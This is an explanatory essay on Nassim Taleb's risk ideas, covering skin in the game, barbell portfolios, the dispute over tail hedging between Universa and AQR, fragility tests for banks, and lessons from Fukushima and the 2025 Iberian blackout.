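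One of Taleb's main proposals in his testimony on the financial research office was to remove the "upside and no downside" for bank staff. Taleb (2013), in *Skin in the Game*, a talk at Stanford University, went further and said that "nobody should ever put someone else at risk". This fits poorly with his advice to insurers two years later, because a cap leaves the losses above it with somebody else, and the insurers he praised did this in almost every contract they signed.

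The two positions are compatible if the party whose loss is capped did not create the danger and whoever bears the rest of the loss agreed to it. An insurer who limits a hurricane policy to $10 million meets both conditions, because it did not cause the hurricane and the factory owner chose the limit and paid less because of it. The reinsurance in the storm example is also acceptable, because the insurer keeps the first $3 million of each claim and so has a reason to check the factory's roof. An exclusion that customers discover only when they make a claim fails the second condition, however well it protects the insurer.

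People who create the danger can also have their losses capped, as long as they can still lose enough to matter to them. Taleb and Sandis ask for penalties "costly enough to be a disincentive", not for equal suffering. A fund manager with nearly all of her savings in the fund meets this standard, even though she cannot lose more than she put in. A company that borrows only from banks also meets it fairly well, because the banks know about limited liability and charge for it.

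People injured by a stranger's activity never agreed to bear the risk and were not paid for it. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, so that an insurer that agreed to cover the risk can pay for much of the harm. Almost every American state requires it of drivers, and nearly all major oil ports require it of tankers. Contracts between businesses can also leave outsiders exposed to risks they never accepted. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms cap most of what it owes a business customer at the previous twelve months' fees. The customer accepted this cap, though with few other suppliers to choose from, but members of the public harmed by the software did not.

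The Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents in the United States, passes Taleb and Sandis's skin-in-the-game test for damage up to $16.3 billion. Reactor operators share losses beyond their own insurance, much as everyone with a stake in a voyage shared its losses under the ancient sea law that Taleb and Sandis admire. Above $16.3 billion the Act fails the test, because the people living near the reactor never agreed to carry the remaining losses. Bankers' bonuses fail it entirely, because bankers can keep them while others bear the later losses.

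Skin in the game also works less well as accidents become rarer and more severe. In the example of the company and its neighbours, the shareholders would refuse the venture only if they stood to lose more than $45 million. If the accident were ten times rarer and ten times worse, that figure would rise to $495 million, far more than the company has. Setting the right penalty would also require knowing how likely the accident was, which Taleb thinks nobody can know.

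Taleb and Sandis also argue that exposure to losses removes bad risk-takers over time, whether or not they calculate their risks, just as reckless drivers eventually crash and leave the road. This works for drivers because crashes are common. A manager whose strategy fails once in fifty years will probably retire before it fails, and the next manager will take over a strategy with an excellent record. The Names had everything at stake and were still ruined, because other people chose the risks for them. Taleb and Sandis concede that their rule is necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

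Where nobody can enforce the rule, they advise changing the system so that errors do less damage. That may be the only option when the possible harm exceeds the wealth of everyone responsible for it. For example, a reactor built far from any city would do less harm in an accident, regardless of who was legally liable.

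## Barbell portfolios and tail hedges, and what they cost

Investors can also cap their losses by choosing what to own. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb suggested keeping 85 to 90 percent of a portfolio in extremely safe assets, such as Treasury bills (short-term loans to the American government), and putting the rest into extremely speculative ones. He calls this a barbell because all the money is at the two extremes of risk, with nothing in between.

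### What the barbell guarantees

Suppose someone has $90,000 in Treasury bills and $10,000 in options and shares in small biotechnology companies. If the risky part becomes worthless, the owner still has $90,000 and some interest. If it rises tenfold, the total is about $190,000. The owner can limit the loss to about 10 percent without knowing the chance of either result.

A common alternative is a portfolio with 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in bonds, whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of roughly 10 percent. If the risky tenth of a barbell has a standard deviation of 100 percent, the whole barbell also has one of roughly 10 percent, so the two portfolios look equally risky by this usual measure. But the 60/40 mix lost 33 percent between November 2007 and February 2009, according to the mathematician Michael Edesess in Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk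 Strategies* (2020). A barbell whose owner had not topped up the risky part could have lost at most about 10 percent.

The floor covers only one round of losses. An owner who loses the whole risky part every year, and refills it to 10 percent of the portfolio each January, has 59 percent of the original money left after five years, before interest.

The barbell also gives up return. Suppose shares earn five percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, and bonds earn the same as bills. The 60/40 mix then earns three points more than bills, and the barbell can match it only if its risky tenth earns 30 points more. An investor can know the worst loss without a forecast, but needs one to judge whether the risky tenth will earn that much.

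### The formal version

*Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) starts from the fact that professional investors rarely know the distribution of their returns but do work under limits on their losses. Each limit sets a level of loss, the chance of exceeding it, and the average loss beyond it (the expected shortfall).

If returns follow a bell curve, three numbers determine its average and standard deviation: a loss threshold, the probability of losing more than that, and the expected shortfall, which is the average loss when the threshold is passed. Suppose a fund accepts a 5 percent chance of losing more than 10 percent, and an expected shortfall of 15 percent. Only one bell curve fits, with an average return of 9.7 percent and a standard deviation of 12 percent. If the fund reduces the shortfall to 12 percent and keeps the other two numbers the same, the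 only curve that fits has an average return of −2.1 percent. Conventional portfolio theory looks for the best trade-off between average return and variance, but here the loss limits already fix both.

Geman and colleagues then drop the assumption of a bell curve. They choose the distribution with the most entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, among all those that satisfy the loss limits and have a given average. This distribution consists of two exponential curves that meet at the chosen level of loss, one covering larger losses and the other covering all better outcomes. With the first set of limits above and an average return of 5 percent, the chance of losing more than 20 percent is about 0.7 percent, and the chance of gaining more than 30 percent is about 8 percent. The result resembles a barbell because the method limits losses strictly and assumes as little as possible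 about gains.

The method is weakest in how it models losses. An exponential curve has a much thinner tail than a power law, and Taleb himself argues that nobody can estimate expected shortfall well when tails are fat. The method is safe only when something other than an estimate limits the losses. In the paper's example, an investor with 80 percent in safe assets cannot lose more than 20 percent, whichever model is used.

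Even this is true partly by definition, because Geman and colleagues do not count changes in the value of the safe asset as risk. In 2022, American prices rose about 6.5 percent while Treasury bills returned about 1.5 percent. Someone with 90 percent in bills who lost the entire risky 10 percent would have been about 14 percent poorer in purchasing power. Governments can also default, as Russia did on its short-term rouble bills in August 1998. Investors who held those bills as the safe end of a barbell would have had no floor.

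### How a tail hedge works

A tail hedge reverses the proportions of a barbell. The investor keeps nearly everything in shares and spends a small amount on put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a set price (the strike).

Suppose a share index stands at 5,000, and a put with a strike of 4,000 and two months to run costs 10 points. The put is 20 percent "out of the money", meaning the index would have to fall by more than 20 percent before the right to sell was worth using. If the index ends above 4,000, the put expires worthless and the buyer loses the 10 points. If the index ends at 3,500, the put pays 500 points, 50 times its cost.

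Hedgers usually sell each put after a month, before it expires, and buy a new one, so in calm times they lose a little every month. If the market falls suddenly, the puts gain value long before the index reaches 4,000, because frightened investors will pay more for protection. The hedger can then sell some of the puts and buy shares while they are cheap. The Irrelevant Investor's *How to Protect Your Portfolio* (2020) describes this pattern of repeated small losses followed by a large gain.

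### Why a losing hedge can raise growth

Large losses do disproportionate damage to wealth over time. A portfolio that falls 10 percent needs an 11 percent gain to recover, and one that falls 50 percent needs a 100 percent gain. A hedge that loses money on average can therefore still increase the value of the whole portfolio over time.

Suppose shares return 12 percent in nine years out of ten and lose 30 percent in the other. A hedge becomes worthless in each ordinary year and earns a profit of eight times its cost in the crash year, so it loses an average of 10 percent of its cost a year. An investor resets the hedge to 3 percent of the portfolio every January.

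| | Shares only | 97% shares, 3% hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Return in an ordinary year | 12% | 8.6% |
| Return in the crash year | −30% | −5.1% |
| Simple average return | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| Compound growth per year | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Value of $100 after ten years | $194 | $200 |

The hedge lowers the average return but raises the growth rate. If it made a profit of only about seven times its cost in a crash, the growth rate would be the same with or without it, and the hedge itself would lose an average of 19 percent a year.

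Mark Spitznagel, founder of the hedge fund Universa, has made this case with market history. In *Those Wonderful Tenbaggers*, Spitznagel (2017) put 3 percent of a portfolio into a hypothetical hedge that lost everything in most years and paid off when the S&P 500 fell by more than 15 percent in a year. In tests on the previous 10, 20 and 100 years, a payoff of about eight times the stake was enough for the portfolio to match shares alone in all three periods, although the hedge itself lost about 20 percent a year on average.

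Spitznagel's payoffs are hypothetical, so they show what a hedge would need to achieve, not what anyone could buy. He warned that a naive imitator would probably fall short. Whether the hedge helps also depends heavily on how often crashes come. In the example above, if the crash came once in twenty years, the hedge would need a profit of 18 times its cost to break even. With a profit of eight times its cost, it would reduce growth from 9.4 to 7.9 percent a year.

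### Universa's 3,612 percent

Spitznagel started Universa in 2007, after running an earlier crash-protection fund with Taleb. Taleb advises the firm but manages none of its investments, according to Segal (2020) in *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World*. When Taleb defends tail hedging, he is also defending a business that benefits from his name.

Between February 19 and March 23, 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell by 34 percent. Universa told clients that it had returned 3,612 percent in March and 4,144 percent for the first quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020). Many later accounts give the larger figure as the return for March alone.

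Universa recommended that clients put 3.33 percent of a portfolio in its fund and the rest in the S&P 500. On Universa's own figures, that portfolio gained 0.4 percent in March, while the index lost 12.4 percent. This was an excellent result, but the portfolio would have more than doubled if the 3.33 percent had earned the headline return of 3,612 percent. That return was on a much smaller base, the capital needed to hold the options over the period.

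Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at AQR, an investment firm that competes with Universa, set out the objection in Bloomberg Opinion's *Those Astronomical Returns Aren't What They Seem*. A homeowner who pays $100 a month for insurance and collects $250,000 after a fire has not earned 249,900 percent. Brown estimated that Universa had calculated its return on about six weeks of premium. He argued that the return should be calculated on the portfolio being protected, which gained 0.4 percent with the hedge and would have lost 12.4 percent without it, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. He weighed this against an average cost of 0.22 percent of the portfolio in each month without a big crash.

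After the March 2020 crash, the hedged investor had 100.4 for every 87.6 held by an unhedged one. That 12.8-point difference covers 58 months of the hedge's cost at 0.22 percent a month, so a similar crash has to come about every five years to pay for the hedge. With compounding, the hedged investor's 14.6 percent advantage covers about 62 months. Brown thought a crash like 2008 would pay for about twenty years. On his estimates, a client who joined in 2008 had paid about twelve years of premiums by 2020 and collected about 25 years' worth.

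Brown warned that his numbers could be somewhat off because Universa's figures were not completely transparent. Someone who had heard the firm's sales pitch put the cost of the hedge at about 1.7 percent of the portfolio a year, according to Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds*. At that rate, the March 2020 gain would pay for seven and a half years of hedging.

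Universa's chief operating officer, Brandon Yarckin, replied with the example of a client who protects $1 billion with $5 million of capital. A 4,000 percent return turns the $5 million into $205 million. The client withdraws $200 million and then loses the remaining $5 million as the market recovers. Ordinary fund accounting, which compounds the monthly returns, would show a loss of $5 million, although the client made $195 million. Yarckin is right that ordinary accounting fails here, but his example also supports Brown, since what matters to the client is a gain of $195 million on a portfolio of $1 billion. Bloomberg interviewed eight current or former managers of such funds, and seven said they reported returns more conventionally.

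The growth of the combined portfolio is a fairer summary of Universa's record. With 2 percent in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500, it grew by 11.8 percent a year over the firm's first fifteen years, compared with 9.6 percent for the index alone. The calculation assumes that clients rebalanced every quarter, adding money to the hedge after it lost value and moving money into shares after it gained. Universa tailors its programmes to each client, so nobody outside the firm can tell how many clients did as well.

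### Asness, AQR and the case for owning fewer shares

Taleb and AQR's founder, Cliff Asness, quarreled on Twitter in May 2020 after Taleb accused the firm of issuing flawed reports about tail hedging. AQR had argued in the reports that a tail hedge's gains in crash months hide its high long-term cost. Put sellers charge more than the expected payout because they take on a risk that nobody wants, so anyone who keeps buying puts should expect to lose money. An investor who fears a crash can instead own fewer shares without paying a premium.

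Roni Israelov, then at AQR, compared a portfolio of shares and puts with a fixed mixture of shares and cash in *Pathetic Protection*. In the worst 1 percent of 20-day periods, the portfolio with puts fell by 9.6 percent and the mixture by 6.6 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Are Puts Efficient at Protecting Downside Risk* (2019).

Israelov argues that puts protect well only when the market's fall coincides with the life of the option. Suppose an investor buys a new one-month put each month, 5 percent out of the money, and the market falls 4 percent a month for five months. None of the puts pays out, and the investor loses 18 percent plus five premiums.

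Puts offset little of the loss in 2022, when shares fell for most of the year as interest rates rose. AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* (2022) reports that an index of shares protected by puts lost 20.8 percent in the first nine months, with the puts contributing a gain of only 3.9 percent. Elm Wealth (2022) calculated that a mixture of 65 percent shares and 35 percent Treasury bills beat the put-protected index by about 8 percent over the year to November. Universa says that it aims to pay out only in the worst crashes, so that clients are not forced to sell and can buy cheaply afterwards.

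AQR prefers trend-following, which means buying whatever has been rising and selling whatever has been falling. An index of such funds gained 35.6 percent in the same nine months of 2022, though it was roughly flat in the crash of 2020. AQR sells trend-following funds, so it has a financial interest in the argument, as Taleb does. Asness added that his firm ran its own tail-risk product, which was "way up" in 2020.

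The strongest reply to AQR is that it tested the wrong options. Edesess pointed out that its July 2020 paper focused on one-month puts 5 percent out of the money and tried none beyond 20 percent, while Universa's gains suggest puts much further out of the money. He ran his own test with real option prices, spending 3.33 percent of the portfolio each January on two-year puts about 60 percent out of the money.

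| Period | Shares with hedge | Shares only | 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 to May 2020, per year | 9.4% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| January 2006 to December 2019, per year | 8.9% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| November 2007 to February 2009, total | −31.8% | −52.2% | −33.3% |
| February to March 2020, total | 13.5% | −20.9% | −12.3% |

Edesess concluded that Taleb was right and Asness wrong, but his test can't support that conclusion. The hedge's lead over plain shares came entirely from the last few months. Without those months, the hedge cost 0.2 points a year and greatly reduced the losses of 2008, which is still a good bargain. But few people trade such distant options, and Edesess expected the advantage to shrink if many more investors bought them.

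Taleb also complained that earlier work by AQR's Antti Ilmanen left out the crash of 1987. AQR's later research starts in 1985, so it includes both that crash and 2008, and it still finds that regularly buying puts reduces long-term returns. This is good evidence against ordinary put-buying, but much weaker evidence about options as far out of the money as those Edesess tested.

### The hedge that CalPERS dropped

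The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, had to sell shares near the bottom of the market in the 2008-2009 crisis. Its ratio of assets to promised pensions has never returned to its earlier level. Its chief investment officer, Ted Eliopoulos, wanted to avoid a repeat, so in August 2017 CalPERS began a trial of hedges from Universa and a second firm, LongTail Alpha, alongside some that CalPERS ran itself. The hedges were meant to protect about $5 billion of shares at first and eventually about a tenth of the share portfolio.

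Ben Meng took over in January 2019 and decided that October to end the programme. CalPERS had exited the Universa hedge by January 2020 and missed a payout of more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020). LongTail Alpha had persuaded Meng to keep its hedge longer, and that hedge made several hundred million dollars before CalPERS closed it on March 31.

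Meng gave three reasons: the hedges cost too much, could not be made large enough for a fund of that size, and were worse than the alternatives. He said the fund's other protections had offset $11 billion of losses in the crash. Taleb replied that those protections had probably cost about $30 billion in missed gains the year before, which he called a back-of-the-envelope figure. His estimate compares the protections with owning more shares, which would also have been riskier.

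In Universa's letter replying to Meng, the former CalPERS officer Ron Lagnado compared the firm's recommended portfolio with a 60/40 mix and with CalPERS's own returns. The hedged portfolio gained 9.9 percent in 2008 and beat the S&P 500 by 3.6 percentage points a year over twelve years, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Universa Debunks CalPERS' Defense of $1 Billion Tail Hedge Miss* (2020). Naked Capitalism, though fiercely critical of CalPERS, accepted that Universa can buy only so many options before it drives up their price.

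Meng had a point about scale, since CalPERS had about $400 billion and the missed billion was about a quarter of one percent of the fund. He also warned, as Taleb had in *Fooled by Randomness*, against judging a decision by its result. The better criticism is that a fund that once had to sell at the bottom has reason to pay more for protection than an investor who can wait. According to Segal, Meng never spoke to Universa about how its strategy worked, which makes it harder to believe that he weighed the hedge carefully.

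### The market falls of 2025 and 2026

American shares fell about 12 percent in four trading days in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, and recovered most of the loss by the end of the month. Hedgeweek's *Black Swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator* reported that Universa made a 100 percent return on capital that month, according to an investor whom Reuters cited. Spitznagel declined to confirm the figure. If Universa measured the return on the same base as in 2020, the gain added only about a third of one percent to a client's portfolio, enough to cover six or seven weeks of the costs Brown estimated.

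Cheaper products for ordinary investors did poorly in the same market fall. AQR's *Buffer Madness* examined 42 "defined outcome" funds, which use options to absorb part of a loss in exchange for part of the gains. From January to April 2025, 83 percent of them fell further than a mixture of shares and cash with the same average exposure to the market. AQR admitted that drawing conclusions from four months was "insane", but the funds had also done badly over five years. Unlike Universa's hedge, many of them protect against moderate falls and stop protecting in severe ones.

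The evidence from 2026 is thinner. AdvisorAnalyst's *Which Defensive Investment Strategies Actually Work?* (2026), a summary of research published in March, rated puts as effective in crashes but expensive over a full market cycle. Hedge funds lost more than 3 percent in the week to November 20, during a sharp fall in AI shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. That figure covers hedge funds of every kind, so it doesn't show how crash protection performed.

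### What records would settle the question

Spitznagel refuses even to confirm that Universa's gains in 2020 came from out-of-the-money options, according to *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day*. To test whether the hedges were worth their cost, an outsider would need the premiums and payouts in dollars for every client since 2007, including those who left, and the size of the portfolio that each hedge protected. The test would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for how much to spend and when to move gains into shares. The right comparison would be a mixture of shares and cash that had the same worst loss.

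Full records would show what the protection has cost so far, but not whether the price was fair. On Brown's figures, the hedge breaks even if crashes like that of March 2020 come every 58 months on average, or about three times in fifteen years. If they come half as often, the hedge loses money on average, but three or more crashes would still occur in about one in five fifteen-year periods. A fund with an excellent fifteen-year record could therefore have been lucky, which is also why Taleb distrusts banks with fifteen years of steady profits.

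## Detecting fragility and building in slack

A contract can cap a loss only if someone else agrees to bear the rest. Banks, dikes and power grids often have to absorb a shock themselves, so the people who run them need to know where these systems are weak. Taleb has proposed a test for this that does not require knowing how likely the shock is.

### Comparing one bad case with its neighbours

The test needs a model that gives the profit f(x) for each value of some variable x, such as unemployment. The tester picks a central value x and a step Δ, and calculates

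H = [f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ)]/2 − f(x).

Suppose a bank would lose $4 billion at 6 percent unemployment, $6 billion at 8 percent and $14 billion at 10 percent. The average of the losses at 6 and 10 percent is $9 billion, $3 billion more than the loss at 8 percent, so H is −$3 billion. If unemployment is equally likely to be 6 or 10 percent, a forecast of 8 percent is right on average, but uncertainty alone makes the bank's average loss $3 billion larger than the forecast implies.

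A negative H means the bank is fragile, because bad news hurts it more than equally good news helps it. An H of zero means the two effects cancel. Taleb calls something with a positive H antifragile, because it gains from disorder.

The test can work even with a poor model. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, compare it to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. If the bank's model understates every loss by $5 billion, H is still −$3 billion.

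This holds only if the model's errors are fairly regular. A model that is right at 6 and 8 percent but predicts a loss of $8 billion instead of $14 billion at 10 percent gives an H of zero. Errors like this are most likely in extreme cases.

*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives the theory behind the test. Taleb and Douady choose a breaking point K and add up the outcomes below it, weighting each by its probability and its distance from the centre. Fragility is the rate at which this total grows as outcomes on the bad side spread out. For a bell curve with K three standard deviations below the mean, a 10 percent increase in the spread multiplies the total by 2.4. A barbell with 80 percent in safe assets has no outcomes below 80 percent of its starting value, so if K is below that level, the total stays at zero however much the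 spread increases.

Taleb and Douady prove that when harm depends on some outside variable, fragility comes from a downward bend in the curve relating the two, so a tester can look for the bend and ignore the probabilities. They expect this bend in anything that has lasted. The earth has nearly 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and if damage were proportional to the size of the shock, these would have worn buildings down long ago.

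### Why debt bends the curve

Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and owes 96. If the assets are equally likely to end up at 90 or 110, the lenders receive 90 or 96, an average of 93. They would have received 96 if the assets had stayed at 100, so H is −3 for them. The shareholders receive nothing or 14, an average of 7 instead of 4, so H is +3 for them. H is zero for the assets. Because of the debt, the lenders bear the harm from uncertainty, or taxpayers do if the government guarantees the debt. A tester who looked only at the shareholders' profits would call the company antifragile.

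Debt can also increase the total loss. A bank that is short of capital may have to sell assets quickly, and the sale pushes down the price of whatever it still owns. Its lenders may then charge it more. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up an enormous bet on share indices. The bank sold about $70 billion of futures in three days and lost €6.4 billion. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less.

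### Twelve banks

The 2012 paper, an International Monetary Fund working paper, applied the test to 12 large American banks. It began with an ordinary stress test in which the economy hardly grew from 2012 to 2016. Judging by history, growth that weak had about a 4 percent chance of happening. Taleb and colleagues then tried total growth over the period that was 3 percentage points lower and 3 points higher. The table shows the results for four of the banks, in percentage points of capital (a bank's own funds as a share of its risk-weighted assets).

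| | Fall in capital in the stress test | Further fall with lower growth | Recovery with higher growth | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 2 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 | −0.45 |
| Bank 3 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | −0.86 |
| Bank 4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.23 |
| Bank 6 | 15.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.03 |

Bank 4 did well in the ordinary stress test, but it was the fourth most fragile of the twelve. Bank 6 had the second-largest fall in capital but was among the less fragile. Even so, a bank that has lost 15 points of capital is in deep trouble whatever its fragility score H. The fragility ranking also depends on which variable is changed. When Taleb and colleagues varied trading income instead of growth, Bank 6 was the most fragile.

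Some of the fragility came from the model's assumptions. The model assumed that banks keep 60 percent of any profit but bear losses in full, so an extra dollar of profit adds 60 cents to capital, while an extra dollar of loss removes a whole dollar. That is realistic, but it guarantees some downward bend in the capital curve. The exercise shows that the test can rank banks differently from a stress test, but not that its ranking is better, because the paper did not check which banks later got into trouble.

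Taleb and Douady claim that their test outperforms every common measure of risk. One of their examples is Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that ran into difficulty days after passing a stress test "with flying colors". The example discredits that stress test but does not show that Taleb and Douady's test would have caught the problem.

### Fannie Mae and the choice of variable

The size of the step matters as much as the choice of variable. If the invented bank lost $5 billion at 7 percent unemployment and $7 billion at 9 percent, a one-point step would give an H of zero, and the tester would miss the jump in losses at 10 percent. Taleb and colleagues suggest repeating the test with other steps but admit that there is no obvious place to stop. Taleb and Douady add that the test can't detect the effect of a variable that the model leaves out. Falkenblog's *Taleb Mishandles Fragility* (2012) objects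 that the formula's inputs, including the breaking point, are subjective.

In 2006 Taleb described the mortgage company Fannie Mae as sitting on a barrel of dynamite. He had told the *New York Times* in 2003 that Fannie Mae and similar companies underestimated the odds of a big move in interest rates, according to the blog Chicago Boyz, which quotes his remarks. The company's chief executive had claimed that it could survive a ten-year depression with interest rates moving six points either way, according to Mises Wire's *Fannie Mae's Risk Larger than Admitted*.

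Defaults sank Fannie Mae, not interest rates. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) reports that early warnings about the two companies focused on interest rates, and that few observers noticed the growing risk from bad loans. Even William Poole, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who warned that their capital was thin, thought they handled default risk very effectively. *Taleb Calls Fannie Mae* (2008) says that Taleb was right for the wrong reason, and that fixing the interest-rate problem in 2003 would not have saved the company.

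The criticism is fair of the 2003 remarks, but less so of the later warning, which named no particular shock and called the company "vulnerable to the slightest hiccup". The two companies' capital was less than 4 percent of their assets, and the legal minimum for loans they guaranteed but did not own was 0.45 percent. More capital would have protected them against losses from either interest rates or defaults. Knowing that a company is weak is therefore enough to justify more capital, but not to choose a more specific remedy, such as a hedge against interest rates.

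### Building to the worst flood on record

The companies' regulator did test them against a fall in house prices. The law required it to base the test on the worst regional losses on record, and it chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The test used that region's house price path, a fall of 11 percent. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters from 2002 to mid-2008. House prices then fell 18 percent across the country.

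Taleb calls the mistake of treating the worst event on record as the worst possible event the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is. In a passage from *Antifragile* reprinted in Value Investing World's *From Nassim Taleb in Antifragile* (2020), he gives the example of scribes in ancient Egypt, who recorded the Nile's high-water mark and used it as the worst case for the future. Anyone who builds a levee only to that mark overlooks that the record flood was itself higher than every flood before it.

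The argument does not depend on fat tails, as the economist Bryan Caplan points out in *A Simple Black Swan Proof* on Bet On It. Suppose people have measured a river's highest level every year for 100 years, and that the climate and the river stay the same. Whatever the distribution of flood levels, the highest flood in a 150-year period is equally likely to come in any year, so the chance of a new record in the next 50 years is one in three. Over the next 100 years, the chance is one in two.

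How much higher the wall should be depends on the distribution of flood heights, because a margin that is ample if the distribution is thin-tailed may add little protection if it is fat-tailed.

Better forecasting would have helped the mortgage regulator too. Frame, Gerardi and Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the regulator had estimated its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Actual defaults in the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted. With regular updates and a few more variables, such as borrowers' credit scores, the model would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. Given the actual fall in house prices, it would have done so at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue. But nobody could have put that fall into the model beforehand without choosing a much harsher case than any on record.

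### Spare capacity, separation and safety margins

Slack is capacity that a system does not need on a normal day. Taleb and Douady propose raising and lowering an airport's traffic by 10 percent to see whether the increase adds more delay than the decrease removes. Suppose planes arrive at random and each occupies the runway for a minute on average. In the simplest queueing model, the average time per plane, including the wait, is 1/(1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of the runway's capacity in use.

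When an airport uses 80 percent of its runway capacity, the average time per plane is 5 minutes. If use is equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent, the average is 3.3 minutes in the first case and 10 in the second, or 6.7 overall, so uncertainty about traffic adds 1.7 minutes. At 50 percent use, the average is 2 minutes, and the same uncertainty of 10 points either way adds only about 5 seconds. The airport would need 60 percent more runway capacity to handle the same traffic at 50 percent use instead of 80.

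Separation means dividing a system into units that can fail independently. If damage grows with the square of a shock, one shock of 10 does 100 units of damage, while ten shocks of 1 do 10 units in total. Taleb told Fortune (O'Keefe 2011, *What's next for nuclear power*) that global connections make goods cheaper but setbacks much harder to handle. A drawback of separation is that the units can't help one another.

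A safety margin is the gap between the load engineers expect and the load that would break a structure. People can add a margin without knowing exactly why they will need it, so it suits Taleb's advice. They still have to choose which load to guard against.

### Fukushima

When Tokyo Electric planned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, it assumed the highest tsunami there would be 3.1 metres, the level a nearby port had recorded after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The builders lowered the site's bluff from about 35 metres to 10 metres above the sea and put the main buildings on it.

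On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. Most of the generators stood in basements. Others were above the water, but the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors flooded. Only one generator kept supplying power, and three reactors melted down over the following days.

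The Fukushima Daiichi plant had plenty of spare generators but not enough separation between them. The one that kept working was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building on higher ground. It supplied two reactors, neither of which melted down. A few more generators and electrical panels on the hillside would probably have prevented much of the disaster, and engineers could have installed them without knowing how high a tsunami might be.

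Parrish's *How Not To Assess Risk* recounts how Taleb uses the Fukushima plant as an example of the Lucretius problem. Taleb writes that its builders prepared for the worst earthquake in history. But their records covered only a few decades, and a tsunami in 1896 had reached 38 metres in places farther up the coast. In 2008 Tokyo Electric's engineers calculated that a similar earthquake off Fukushima could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the plant. Managers doubted the figure and asked an engineering society to study the method. The company had built no new defences by 2011.

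A good forecast could have helped, and the company had one, but managers did not act on it because they thought it was too uncertain to justify a sea wall. Taleb's approach would have been useful here, since cheap protection such as waterproof doors would have been worth buying even if the estimate was probably wrong.

The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, survived a wave of about 13 metres. Its owner had built it 14.8 metres above the sea, although the early estimate of tsunami height at the site was only about 3 metres. An engineer had insisted on the height because he knew of a great tsunami in 869. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the margin was barely enough.

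### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. More than 50 million people lost electricity, many of them until late that night. Spain had plenty of power stations available and was exporting power, so spare generating capacity would not have helped.

The problem was high voltage. Long lines carrying little power tend to push voltage up, and grid operators rely on certain power stations to pull it back down. That day the Spanish operator had scheduled fewer of these stations than on any earlier day of the year. One had dropped out the evening before, and the operator had not replaced it for the daytime hours. Most solar and wind farms were not responding to changes in voltage, because Spanish rules did not require them to.

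Around noon, power flows across the grid began to swing. Operators calmed the swings, but doing so raised the voltage. Some generators then disconnected to avoid damage, and each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused others to disconnect. A small rise in voltage had been harmless, but a slightly larger one brought down the grid, so a fragility test that raised the voltage too little would have found nothing wrong.

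More stations able to control voltage would probably have stopped the cascade. According to the Spanish government, some of the stations running also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and some generators disconnected too early. The power companies and the grid operator blame each other. The operator had calculated how many stations it needed, so a better model would have helped. But if that model assumed every station would perform as required, the operator would still have needed spare stations.

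Separation protected the rest of Europe, which kept its power when the lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically. Portugal had no such protection because its grid connects only to Spain's. The operators then restarted the system using power from France and Morocco as well as their own hydroelectric plants. Since the same connections can spread a failure and speed the recovery, separation is most useful when operators can quickly reverse it.

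### What backups and margins cost

Backups protect much less than they seem to if one cause can disable all of them. Suppose a generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. If failures are independent, two generators both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and three fail once in a million. Now suppose one failure in ten has a cause that affects every generator, such as a flood. Two generators then both fail about once in 930 attempts, and three about once in 1,000. The third generator adds almost no protection, whereas moving the second one uphill could add a great deal.

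Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that backups can make a system less safe. One reason is that extra parts can cause accidents. In 1966 a metal plate added for safety came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, blocked the coolant, and caused some of the fuel to melt. Sagan applies the argument to guards at nuclear sites. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief, the chance that at least one is willing is about 10 percent with 100 guards and about 18 percent with 200.

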